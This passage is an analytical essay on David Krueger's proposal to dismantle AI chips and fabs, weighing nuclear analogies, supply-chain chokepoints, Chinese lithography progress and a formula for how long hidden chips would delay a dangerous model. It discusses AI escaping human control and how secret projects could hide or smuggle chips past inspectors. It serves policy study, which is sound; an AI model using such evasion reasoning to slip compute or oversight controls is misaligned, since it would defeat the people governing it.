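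Joy also predicted that by 2030 people would be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought was enough for intelligent robots. Hardware that fast arrived early, since a home computer in 2000 did very roughly a billion operations a second and an H100 does about a million times as many, though less precisely. But one H100 was far from enough, because training a leading model took more than 100,000 of them. So far, Joy has been wrong that small groups could build the most advanced AI with knowledge alone, but right that nobody can take that knowledge back once it is public.

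This makes Krueger's proposal easier to carry out than Joy's. Joy wanted to restrict what people learn, while Krueger wants to take away machines, which could be done without restricting textbooks.

### Kurzweil, Brown and Duguid

Kurzweil had helped bring these dangers to Joy's attention and agreed that they were real, but in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he objected to giving up whole fields because of them. He argued that nanotechnology resulted from a general trend towards making things smaller, which many groups were following for different reasons, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. He expected a ban to deprive cancer patients of new treatments and to drive the work underground, leaving the expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists.

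The objection that developers could evade a ban by working in secret applies more to small laboratories than to the largest AI developers. A data centre that uses as much power as a small city is hard to hide, so a ban on huge training runs would be hard to evade this way. A group adapting a published model on a few dozen chips could easily hide its work.

Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a guideline against building devices that could replicate in the natural environment, and he liked a design in which tiny machines could copy themselves only with instructions from a secure central server. He found the example of computer viruses reassuring. He thought they did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers did good, because defences had kept up with them. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox make this example less reassuring, because the fix itself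 revealed where to attack. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws sooner, but users still have to install the fixes in time.

John Seely Brown, of Xerox's research laboratory PARC, and the writer Paul Duguid thought that Joy's forecast left out society. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) gave examples of predictions that failed because forecasters looked only at the technology. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified crops also seemed unstoppable until protesters, regulators and shoppers intervened. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a type of modified maize, then had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with contaminated crops.

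They also argued that nothing replicates entirely by itself. An invasive seaweed spreads along a coast because the water suits it and no predators eat it. People can often stop something from replicating by changing its surroundings, as they did with diseases by building sewers and washing their hands.

Brown and Duguid wrote in their reply that computer scientists were almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, a claim that has dated badly. Their point about surroundings has held up better, and it supports dismantling more than they probably intended. A model can't run without hardware, so removing hardware changes the surroundings it depends on. But they also warned that exaggerated fears lead to harmful remedies, citing the economist Thomas Malthus, whose predictions of overpopulation helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor in nineteenth-century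 England.

### Uranium and chips

Joy compared his three technologies with nuclear weapons, and people now make the same comparison with AI. Stuart Russell thought the AI comparison was misleading. In a 2015 remark that Pueyo quotes, he said that nuclear rules deal with objects and materials, while rules for AI would have to deal with "a bewildering variety of software that we cannot yet describe".

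In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that AI also depends on hardware, because the most capable systems need huge amounts of compute. Like enriched uranium, compute in such quantities is scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Aguirre thinks chips are even easier to control than uranium, because manufacturers can build locks into them. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. Kurzweil's tiny machines would have been controlled in a similar way, by waiting for instructions from a central server.

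Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI and nuclear technology are similar in their materials but think the differences matter more. They note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the compute needed to build AI models. But a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can forbid those steps and still allow nuclear power. AI has no such dividing line, because the same model might help a chemist design a medicine and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

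AI is also harder to detect than nuclear technology, because a model can cross a border as a file, whereas intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing reactors, fuel or centrifuges. More organisations build AI, too. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, while companies around the world produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments can control who has the chips to build advanced models, but that preventing finished models from spreading will be nearly impossible. They therefore place more emphasis on agreements about how countries use AI.

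Russell and Aguirre are largely describing different stages. Before training, AI resembles a nuclear programme, with expensive equipment in large buildings. After publication it is software, as Russell said. A developer that has trained one model can make a million copies without training another, whereas a country that wants a second bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

Chips also resemble centrifuges more than uranium, because using them does not consume them. A hidden group of chips could train one model after another until the hardware failed. Better methods would make each model stronger, and Aguirre concedes that limits on compute might eventually need to be much tighter, or might stop mattering. Unlike enriched uranium, which lasts longer than any civilisation has, AI chips wear out in constant use. So if nobody was making new ones, any chips a government missed would remain a problem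 for years or perhaps decades.

### Whether people could forget how to make the bomb

Whether people would rebuild a dismantled technology depends partly on whether they can forget how to make it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as information, and they disputed the common assumption that nuclear weapons can't be forgotten. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down and perhaps could not. Their example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a manual. If weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, this knowledge would die with them. People could build nuclear weapons again, but they would partly have to reinvent them.

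A version of the article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* sets out three kinds of evidence. The first is the history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. When it opened in 1943, physicists already understood the basic idea, and one of them, Eugene Wigner, warned a friend not to join because the work would be too easy. The original plan was for fewer than 50 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

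MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even programs with up to a million lines of code could not fully predict an explosion, so they relied on judgement built up through years of testing. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One man had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and given up. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

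The last kind of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy a nuclear bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American design, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took five years, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had worked in different parts of the laboratory, and none had learned how to make containers for molten plutonium. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still spent several years getting part of it to work. An American official remarked that having the instructions for a bomb doesn't mean a country can build one on the first try.

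Equipment did not replace skill either. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but after about fifteen years of effort it still had no nuclear bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. It was short of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid had also made its main reactor unusable.

This evidence is only suggestive. Most of these countries had to produce their own uranium or plutonium while designing the bomb, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an incomplete list of what a state needs, including processing plants, money and institutions able to manage large construction projects. A shortage of any of these could cause a delay. The designers also had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on the nuclear tests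 through which they had acquired it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi add three reservations about how far uninvention could go. People would know that a bomb was possible, which would encourage them to keep trying. They could learn some of the skills elsewhere, for example in nuclear power stations. And a group content with a crude weapon might not need most of this expertise. The hydrogen bomb also seems to have depended less on tacit knowledge, since three of the next four countries to move from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had.

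Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* called permanent disarmament more a political problem than a technical one. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, goes further, arguing that a country would have to unmake its whole weapons complex, including its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. For AI, that would mean closing training programmes and research centres as well as fabs, and persuading people not to want the chips back.

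### Whether people could forget how to make AI chips

Krueger makes a similar argument about TSMC. He says that no single employee knows how to make its most advanced chips and that only the company as a team can do it. In his view, this is why Chinese industrial espionage has failed at TSMC after succeeding in other industries.

The history of the bomb makes this plausible, since twenty scientists from Los Alamos could not bring home everything they needed. One engineer leaving TSMC would be even less likely to do so. Even TSMC has had trouble moving its skills. In 2023 it delayed the opening of its first advanced fab in Arizona, partly because local workers lacked experience, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. Intel, another chipmaker, long had a policy of copying every detail of a successful fab in the next one, down to the pipework, because its engineers could not always tell which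 details mattered.

But Krueger overstates how well teamwork protects chipmaking knowledge. Several countries build airliners, even though no single person could build one alone. A rival's chances depend on how many experienced people it needs and how quickly the rest of its staff can learn from them. In 2017 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, hired Liang Mong-song, a former senior research director at TSMC. Five years later analysts found that SMIC was selling chips comparable to those TSMC had introduced in 2018. Liang was only part of the reason, because SMIC had also bought foreign machines and recruited other engineers from Taiwan. Still, a few experienced people can save a company years if it already knows how to make simpler chips.

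Krueger wants people to keep their laptops and phones, which will eventually need replacing. If older fabs stay open to supply the replacements, thousands of engineers will keep practising most of the skills that advanced chips require, much as nuclear power stations preserve some of the skills behind the bomb. TSMC took about nine years to get from the generation of chips it introduced in 2011 to the one behind the H100. A company starting again from the older generation might need less time if it could get the machines, because it would know that the goal was achievable and roughly how others had reached it. Closing the older fabs too would make the skills more likely to be forgotten, but people would then have to give up much more than AI.

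Forgetting would also be slow. MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a break of about two generations. TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people, and an engineer who is 30 today could still be teaching others in the 2060s. For the first few decades, dismantling would depend on keeping these people from returning to their old work. Krueger suggests monitoring people who worked in the relevant industries, which he thinks would fall far short of mass surveillance.

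Chipmakers have also written down far more than bomb designers had in the 1940s. Their machines run on stored settings and record what happens at each step, and patents and journals describe many of the processes. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that tacit knowledge can become explicit as people systematise it and build it into machines. Iraq's experience suggests that a country would still struggle to use such machines without skilled staff. If governments had also closed the companies that make the machines, the country would have to build its own.

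AI could make relearning faster. A model trained on the technical literature can answer a new engineer's questions, and one trained on a fab's records might suggest why a batch of chips failed. Tacit knowledge limits this help, because a model cannot learn from experience that nobody recorded. Its suggestions would also need testing in a working fab, just as weapons designers needed test explosions to check their computer programs. But published models would survive even if every AI company closed, so people trying to make AI chips again could start with an assistant that the makers of the first AI chips did not have.

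## Removing AI chips and the factories that make them

Even after governments carried out Krueger's plan, people might be able to build AI without relearning chipmaking. They could use chips that inspectors had missed, and better methods might let them do with a few hundred chips what now takes thousands. How long the plan would work therefore depends on how completely governments cut off new chips, how many old ones they miss and how fast methods improve.

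### What governments would do

Krueger proposes systematically dismantling the compute supply chain. Governments would shut down the most advanced chip factories and much of the business of the companies that develop AI hardware, and would buy out the owners. They would also take existing AI chips out of use. Anyone with chips that officials didn't know about could sell them to the government, perhaps at a big mark-up. Afterwards, governments would check one another for cheating and watch former chip engineers for signs that they were starting again.

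Governments would have to remove both the chips and the factories, because factories left open would soon replace the chips, and closing only the factories would leave AI companies with chips that would keep working for years.

One of Krueger's arguments for early removal is that governments may otherwise act in a panic. He imagines an "AI Chernobyl", a sudden disaster that kills many people, after which governments rush to stop AI by any means. They might bomb data centres and start a world war. Orderly buyouts would be better than that, but this is a reason to act early only if such a disaster is fairly likely, and many of his opponents think it isn't.

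He is also vague about how far the closures would go. He mentions mines as well as factories, but without the mines nobody could make the phones and laptops he wants people to keep. A proposal that allowed for these devices would leave the mines open and close only the advanced fabs and the companies that equip them.

### The chokepoints

Krueger thinks the plan is feasible because the supply chain has several chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that stopping those suppliers would halt every later stage. Chipmakers coat a thin disc of very pure silicon with a light-sensitive material. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the disc or add new material. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns, which allow more computing on each chip. The most advanced machines use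 extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older ones use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), mostly at 193 nanometres.

Mines in the Spruce Pine district of North Carolina produce very pure quartz, which other companies make into the crucibles for melting silicon. Krueger is slightly wrong to write that most high-quality silicon comes from there, because the silicon itself comes from several countries. The mines are a poor place to intervene, because makers of ordinary chips and solar panels need the same crucibles and companies keep stocks. When Hurricane Helene closed the mines in September 2024, chip production continued, and the mines reopened within weeks.

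Krueger's claims about lithography are more accurate. The Dutch company ASML makes the only EUV machines in commercial use, and the German company Zeiss makes their optics. Krueger calls these lenses, but they are mirrors, because glass absorbs EUV light. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

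Krueger says there is really only one company with the most advanced fabs, TSMC. In 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. But a government listing fabs to close would also need to include Samsung's and Intel's, because both companies have EUV machines and would be happy to take TSMC's customers. Krueger himself says they are only a few years behind TSMC.

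His list of countries that host the main parts of the chain leaves out South Korea, though two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the special fast memory that AI chips need. This gives governments another chokepoint, but it also means that one more government has to agree.

The chokepoints differ in how quickly closing them would work:

| What governments close | Who runs it | When new AI chips would stop |
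|---|---|---|
| Quartz mines at Spruce Pine | Two mining companies | When stocks ran out |
| Production of EUV machines | ASML, with optics from Zeiss | Over years, as the fabs' existing machines wore out |
| Advanced fabs | Mainly TSMC, Samsung and Intel | Within months |

Closing ASML would therefore mainly stop anyone from building new fabs later. Governments would have to close existing fabs to stop chip production soon.

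Chip design is a much weaker chokepoint than Nvidia's market share suggests. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and a design is a file that someone can copy. If Nvidia closed, TSMC would still make chips for Google and Amazon.

### What China could still make

The United States and its allies could close all of these companies without China's agreement, but China has its own chip industry. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has no EUV machines because of export controls. SMIC makes its best chips with DUV machines, mostly from ASML, by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. This is slower and wastes more chips. Sastry and colleagues mentioned this possibility in a footnote and warned that it would be less efficient. The chips are still good enough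 for AI. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips are about as advanced as Nvidia's A100, which developers used to train many of the leading models of 2022 and 2023.

SMIC would gradually lose this ability if ASML stopped supplying parts and China had no machines of its own. However, Li (2026) reported in July 2026, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, that China had begun producing the most advanced type of DUV machine. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information, added that SMIC and two other chipmakers were due to receive the first ones that year. A month before Li's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would make such machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s.

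The forecast could still turn out right, because a few machines are not commercial scale. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. A large fab needs dozens, so at that rate China would take years to equip one. More work also remains after a machine is delivered. In October, Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean specialist, said he had not yet heard of a similar Chinese machine, announced a few years earlier, going into mass production.

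China is much further behind in EUV. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, recently showed a prototype of an EUV light source and says it is 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial sources produce hundreds of watts, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. The experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspected that the announcements had other purposes, such as attracting state money or persuading the United States that its export controls were pointless.

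Krueger is right that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies in allied countries, but AI does not strictly require them. If the allies closed their fabs and China kept its own open, China would have the best chip industry in the world, though a small and inefficient one, and a strong reason to expand it. The plan would then slow AI a great deal without stopping it.

### Buying the companies and the chips

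Buying out the companies would be expensive. In late 2025 investors valued Nvidia at more than $4 trillion and TSMC at more than $1 trillion. Much of that value came from expected sales of AI chips, so governments and shareholders would mostly be arguing over compensation for profits that the companies would never make. A government that banned the AI chip business instead might pay far less, depending on how much compensation its courts required.

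The chips would be cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of well over 10 million H100s. At the mid-2025 price of $30,000 each, 10 million H100s would cost $300 billion, just over a third of what the five biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026. Most of the chips are in large data centres whose owners are well known, and officials could collect those without offering a mark-up.

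The buyback is for the rest, such as chips that smugglers have sold, or old servers in universities and small companies. A university would probably accept a generous offer. Someone secretly training a dangerous model would refuse, but would have fewer people to buy chips from once everyone else had sold. But chips would become more valuable as they became rarer. A government might have to keep raising its price to outbid the black market, and owners who expected this would wait to sell.

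Officials also need to know how many chips to look for. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry of AI chips, which would let officials compare the number of chips the fabs had sold with the number collected. The registry would work far better for chips sold after it began than for the millions already sold.

### The version that keeps the chips

The milder plan in *If Anyone Builds It*, which bans new AI chips but keeps existing ones running, depends on close supervision. Inspectors would have to visit data centres and take measurements to check that nobody was using the chips to develop stronger models. Remote checks would be less intrusive, but they would require new chips with better security, so governments would have to exempt some AI chip production from the ban to use them.

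Leaving the chips in place under inspection would take much less away from users than Krueger's plan, but it would be easier to reverse. A government that expelled the inspectors could start training a stronger model the same day, whereas under Krueger's plan it would first have to find or make the chips.

Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict research more than Krueger would. They want to outlaw some AI experiments and require government approval to publish or share certain methods. They estimate that only hundreds or a few thousand people, counting the staff of the top companies, now have the skills to improve AI algorithms, though tens of millions of software engineers might learn. They think most of these people would obey a law restricting such research. Governments could also pay them to do harmless work, as the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Yudkowsky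 and Soares also cite as a precedent a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with DNA.

Such a law would be difficult to write. The advances listed in *If Anyone Builds It* include FlashAttention, a way of arranging certain calculations so that AI chips do them faster. The same method speeds up the training of chatbots and of models used to study proteins, so a censor could not allow one use and forbid the other.

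### How long the leftover chips would take

Suppose governments closed every advanced fab and removed every AI chip they could find, and a secret project got hold of some of the rest. Let C be the compute that a dangerous model needs today, and R the compute that the project's chips deliver in a year. Let e be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, so that e = 6 means the same model needs only a sixth as much compute after each year. After t years the model needs C divided by e to the power t. The project can train it in a year once that figure has fallen to R, which happens when

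t = ln(C/R) / ln(e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This t is the delay that removing the chips would achieve.

An H100 can in theory do nearly 10^15 operations a second, but in a real training run it does about 4 × 10^14, partly because it has to wait for data. Sixteen of them, enough to fill two ordinary servers, would do 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. If C is 10^26 operations, the model needs about 500 times as many. If e is 6, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 83 after one year, 14 after two and 2.3 after three, and it closes after about three and a half years.

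| Yearly gain in efficiency (e) | 16 chips | 100 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 years | 11 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 5.6 years | 4 years | 1.9 years |
| 6 | 3.5 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 50 | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |

The project would then need another year for training. With about 8,000 chips, it could start training without waiting for better methods. Those chips would be less than a thousandth of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have to find more than 99.9% of the stock to be sure of any delay.

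Hiding 8,000 chips would be hard but might be possible. If Anyone Builds It considers a data centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, an American military bunker with its own diesel generators. The generators could probably run about 10,000 of the most advanced chips, and a long training run would need roughly one tank truck of fuel a day. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that someone would notice the deliveries, and they assumed that a leading model took more than 100,000 chips. But if 10^26 operations are enough, 10,000 H100s could perform them in under ten months. The deliveries might not stand out either, since many factories receive more than one truck a day.

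Finding every AI chip would not make the delay permanent either, because gaming cards would remain. A high-end card does perhaps a sixth of the work of an H100, so about a hundred could do as much arithmetic as the sixteen chips. They would be much less practical, since they have less memory and slower connections. Sastry and colleagues did not expect scattered consumer devices to be suitable for training the most powerful models, which need very fast links between chips. But a group with fifteen years might find a way around these limits. Krueger's broader version, which would also remove older kinds of chips, would make that harder.

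Governments can lengthen the delay more by slowing research than by searching harder. Cutting the project from 1,000 chips to 16 triples the delay, while lowering e from 6 to 1.5 more than quadruples it, regardless of the number of chips. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case for restricting research, although such restrictions would limit scientists' freedom more than Krueger's plan would.

### How much compute a dangerous model needs

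The figure of 10^26 comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic used less compute than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

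The news alarmed people who hope to control AI through its hardware. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it really bad news for most proposed agreements of this kind. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest model had used about three times as much computation. Other developers certainly use more. The highest estimate in the database that Our World in Data presents is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

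Nobody knows how much compute a model would need before it could escape human control. Today's models have not escaped, which suggests that C is higher than 10^26, at least for the danger that worries Krueger most. Each tenfold increase in C adds 1.3 years to the delay if e is 6 and 5.7 years if e is 1.5. If superintelligence took a thousand times as much compute as a current Claude model, sixteen chips would need about 7 years if e is 6 and 32 years if e is 1.5. For someone who mainly fears criminals using AI to attack computers, C may be well below 10^26, and removal would cause a shorter delay.

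The calculation also assumes that the project starts from nothing, but it could download an open-weight model and improve it. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers, can add a lot of ability. Radar Digital gives the example of three successive versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A project that needed only this later stage could save a large part of C. It would still need enough memory, and sixteen H100s could not hold even the compressed version of Kimi K3.

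Other factors have the opposite effect. C covers only the final training run, not the many experiments developers do beforehand. A small group that had lost contact with other researchers would probably make serious mistakes, and a run that failed after eleven months would set it back another year.

### Whether methods would keep improving

The usual value for e comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. They assumed that

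ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a model's methods and k for how much extra compute helps. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had built in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

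The estimate is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50. They worked out k from only three families of models, with four models in each, and the newest family suggested a gain of about 20-fold a year. If e is 1, methods don't improve and the delay never ends, while if e is 50, a project with a thousand chips would have to wait about six months.

All of these numbers come from years in which researchers had more compute each year. *My picture of the present in AI* lists labour and compute for experiments among the inputs to algorithmic progress. Researchers try many ideas and keep the few that work. Without their chips, they could test far fewer, and most would also lose their jobs, so e would probably fall.

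Many improvements also work well only at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. This design might save 10% in a small training run of 10^20 operations, but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Researchers with only small computers might reject such a method, or never discover it, because it would hardly help them.

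How far e would fall is much less clear. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured progress on a small scale by training models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, the two gains come to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. With e = 1.9, sixteen chips would need almost 10 years and a thousand a little over 3.

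That is probably a better guide than 6 to what could happen without large data centres, but it isn't a lower limit. The biggest of these training runs took 10^19 operations, which one H100 could do in about seven hours, so experiments of this size would still be possible even after a very thorough removal. Most of the gain came from collecting and filtering text, and ordinary processors can do much of that work. However, Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning, and they relied on methods and data that others had developed, in some cases using far more compute.

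AI itself adds to the uncertainty. Published models can already write code and suggest experiments, so a small group could get more done than one of the same size could in 2019, but the group would have to run the models on the same few chips it needed for training. A value of 1.5 is reasonable for a world that had removed the chips and also discouraged the research. If the research were not discouraged, 2 or 3 seems more likely, and a thousand hidden chips would then be enough within about three years.

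### A jump when the chips came back

Researchers might also save up better methods during the ban and use them all as soon as it ended. Anthropic raised a similar problem in response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree to limit how well their models predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's objection that companies at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models, and would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

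The size of the jump, like the delay, depends on e. After five years at e = 1.5, a training run with the old amount of compute would achieve as much as a run with 7.6 times that compute would have achieved before. At e = 6, the multiple would be almost 7,800. People would then face a far stronger model without having experienced the stages in between.

This is a more serious problem for a limit on training than for dismantling. Companies that obeyed a limit could still run thousands of smaller experiments, because they would keep the chips, staff and income that dismantling would take away. If losing the chips made methods improve more slowly, the ban would last longer and the jump at the end would be smaller. Krueger's plan also has an advantage over Yudkowsky and Soares's, in which the existing chips would still be in their data centres when the ban ended. If governments had destroyed the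 chips and the fabs, companies would need years to rebuild them, so compute would return gradually and AI would improve in steps.

The danger is that the jump would be sudden, leaving less time to find and correct mistakes. AI would still be no further along than it would have been without a ban, since companies would then have had both the new methods and many more chips.

Researchers could use the delay to learn how to control superintelligence, but much of that work consists of experiments on large models, which would be very difficult without AI chips. Yudkowsky and Soares's version would make these experiments easier because it keeps some monitored chips.

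### Manheim's doubts about chip policy

The policy researcher David Manheim doubts that controlling where chips are made achieves much. He was writing about American attempts to stay ahead of China, but some of his points also apply to dismantling. He argues that if dangerous AI arrives within a few years, chip policy will come too late, because a new fab takes years to build and the important chips are already in use. If AI develops slowly, the countries that use it most will benefit most, wherever the chips are made. He also expects chips to go to whoever will pay for them, because a ban works like a large tax and smuggling will continue as long as it is profitable enough.

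The point about timing is a good objection to closing fabs, but it doesn't apply to the other half of Krueger's plan, which is to remove the chips already in use. The loss of AI's economic benefits is also a weak objection, because Krueger accepts that loss.

Smuggling is a bigger problem. Even if nobody made new chips, smuggling the old ones might be enough. High prices would draw chips from universities, warehouses and small companies to the richest secret buyer. At e = 6, sixty groups with sixteen chips each would have to wait 3.5 years, while one buyer with all 960 chips would wait about 1.2 years.

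People who work on chip policy replied to Manheim that controls don't have to be perfect. Sanctions have not stopped Russia from selling oil, but they have forced it to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price. Similarly, the United States could keep a large lead over China even if some chips got through. Manheim conceded that export controls on chips probably do matter and concluded that the whole question was very unclear. This reply doesn't help Krueger as much. A country that wants to stay ahead of a rival can tolerate a leak of 5%, but 5% of the world's chips would be more than 500,000 H100s, enough for about sixty training runs of 10^26 operations a year.

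Manheim also expects Chinese investment to overwhelm Western chip production after about 2035. The industry association SEMI forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than half of the roughly $70 billion that its main competitors, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would spend together. If these countries dismantled their fabs and China did not, China would no longer have to catch up with them.

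### The price of waiting

Krueger admits that his plan gets less effective over time, and the formula can be used to estimate how fast. If governments waited one more year, with e at 6, C would fall to a sixth of its present value. If the world's stock of chips doubled in that year and inspectors missed the same share, R would double, so the ratio of C to R would be a twelfth of what it is now. If removal then reduced e to 1.5, a group that would have 16 chips if removal happened now would have 32 instead, and its delay would be about 9 years rather than 15. A group that would have 1,000 chips now would have 2,000 and could start training immediately.

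In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, one of the main advocates of controlling AI through hardware, discussed how better algorithms might one day let someone train a dangerous model on a home computer. According to the interviewers' summary, governments have a decade or two before that happens. By the same formula, a single gaming card with enough memory could train a model that now takes 10^26 operations about 6 years from now if e = 6, or 27 years from now if e = 1.5.

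For the time after that, Heim proposed relying on defence. He hoped that governments and large companies would always have much better AI than criminals and could use it to protect everyone else. Dismantling would remove this protection. At the end of the delay, a secret project with a few hundred chips might have the strongest AI in the world, and nobody else would have the hardware to respond. Krueger's supporters can answer that defence would be useless against a superintelligence anyway, and that a head start would not help governments if they lost control of it first.

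Governments could reduce the harm from delay by freezing the sale of new AI chips and starting to register existing ones while they negotiated over what to destroy. That would keep R from growing, but C would keep falling for as long as companies could use their current chips to look for better methods.

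## What else depends on advanced computing

Krueger says that consumers would lose little except AI if governments reversed ten years of progress in AI hardware, because phones and laptops have barely improved in that time. Critics reply that medicine, finance, research and trade need computing too. One critic compared his plan to fighting cholera by cutting off the water supply. But during the 1854 cholera outbreak in Soho, London, officials took the handle off one contaminated pump, and people fetched water from others. Krueger's plan would be bearable in the same way if other computers could do most of the useful work that AI chips do now.

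### Which chips do which jobs

Krueger's plan would not restrict most of the world's chips, which are cheap and made with methods more than ten years old. These chips control car engines, washing machines, factory equipment and hospital devices such as infusion pumps. Economies depend on them heavily. In 2021 carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than planned because they could not get enough of these chips, some of which cost about a dollar.

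Phones, laptops and servers use more advanced general-purpose chips. Servers hold bank accounts, hospital records and airline bookings. Weather services have long run forecasts on such chips too. Critics who say modern life depends on computing mostly mean these machines, which Krueger would also leave in place at first.

Besides companies that run chatbots and recommender systems, scientists, governments and hospitals rely on AI chips or similar processors. Biologists use AI chips to predict the shapes of proteins. El Capitan, the supercomputer on which the US government simulates nuclear weapons, gets its speed from chips closely related to those AMD sells to AI companies. Hospitals use similar processors to plan radiotherapy and to turn a scanner's raw measurements into pictures. Many of the programs that look for tumours in those pictures are small enough to run on an ordinary processor,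 though more slowly.

| What governments take away | What stops almost at once | What runs down over the following years |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Big chatbots, training of large models, many recommender systems, some scientific simulations | Little, because factories can still replace other computers |
| AI chips and advanced fabs | Big chatbots, training of large models, many recommender systems, some scientific simulations | Recent phones, laptops and servers, as they wear out |
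| All large data centres | Chatbots, much online banking and shopping, hospital records in the cloud | Companies that cannot move to machines of their own |
| All modern industry | Electricity, piped water, most food deliveries | Stocks of medicine, fuel and spare parts |

In 2016 people had smartphones, online banking and MRI scanners, so Krueger is broadly right about AI chips. But organisations have since changed how they work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that a quarter of American workplaces use AI, and more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. If a company that has replaced its translators with a model switched the model off, it would have to hire translators again to work as it did in 2016.

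His claim is weaker for the fabs. If governments closed every factory more advanced than those of 2016, new phones would resemble the phones of that year, which most people could live with. Servers would be a bigger problem, since older designs use several times as much electricity for the same work. The remaining fabs would probably also lack the capacity to supply everyone at first. Closing only AI chip production might instead make laptops cheaper, because AI companies would no longer be bidding for chips and memory. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that demand for chips has pushed up the price of computers and related equipment, which rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

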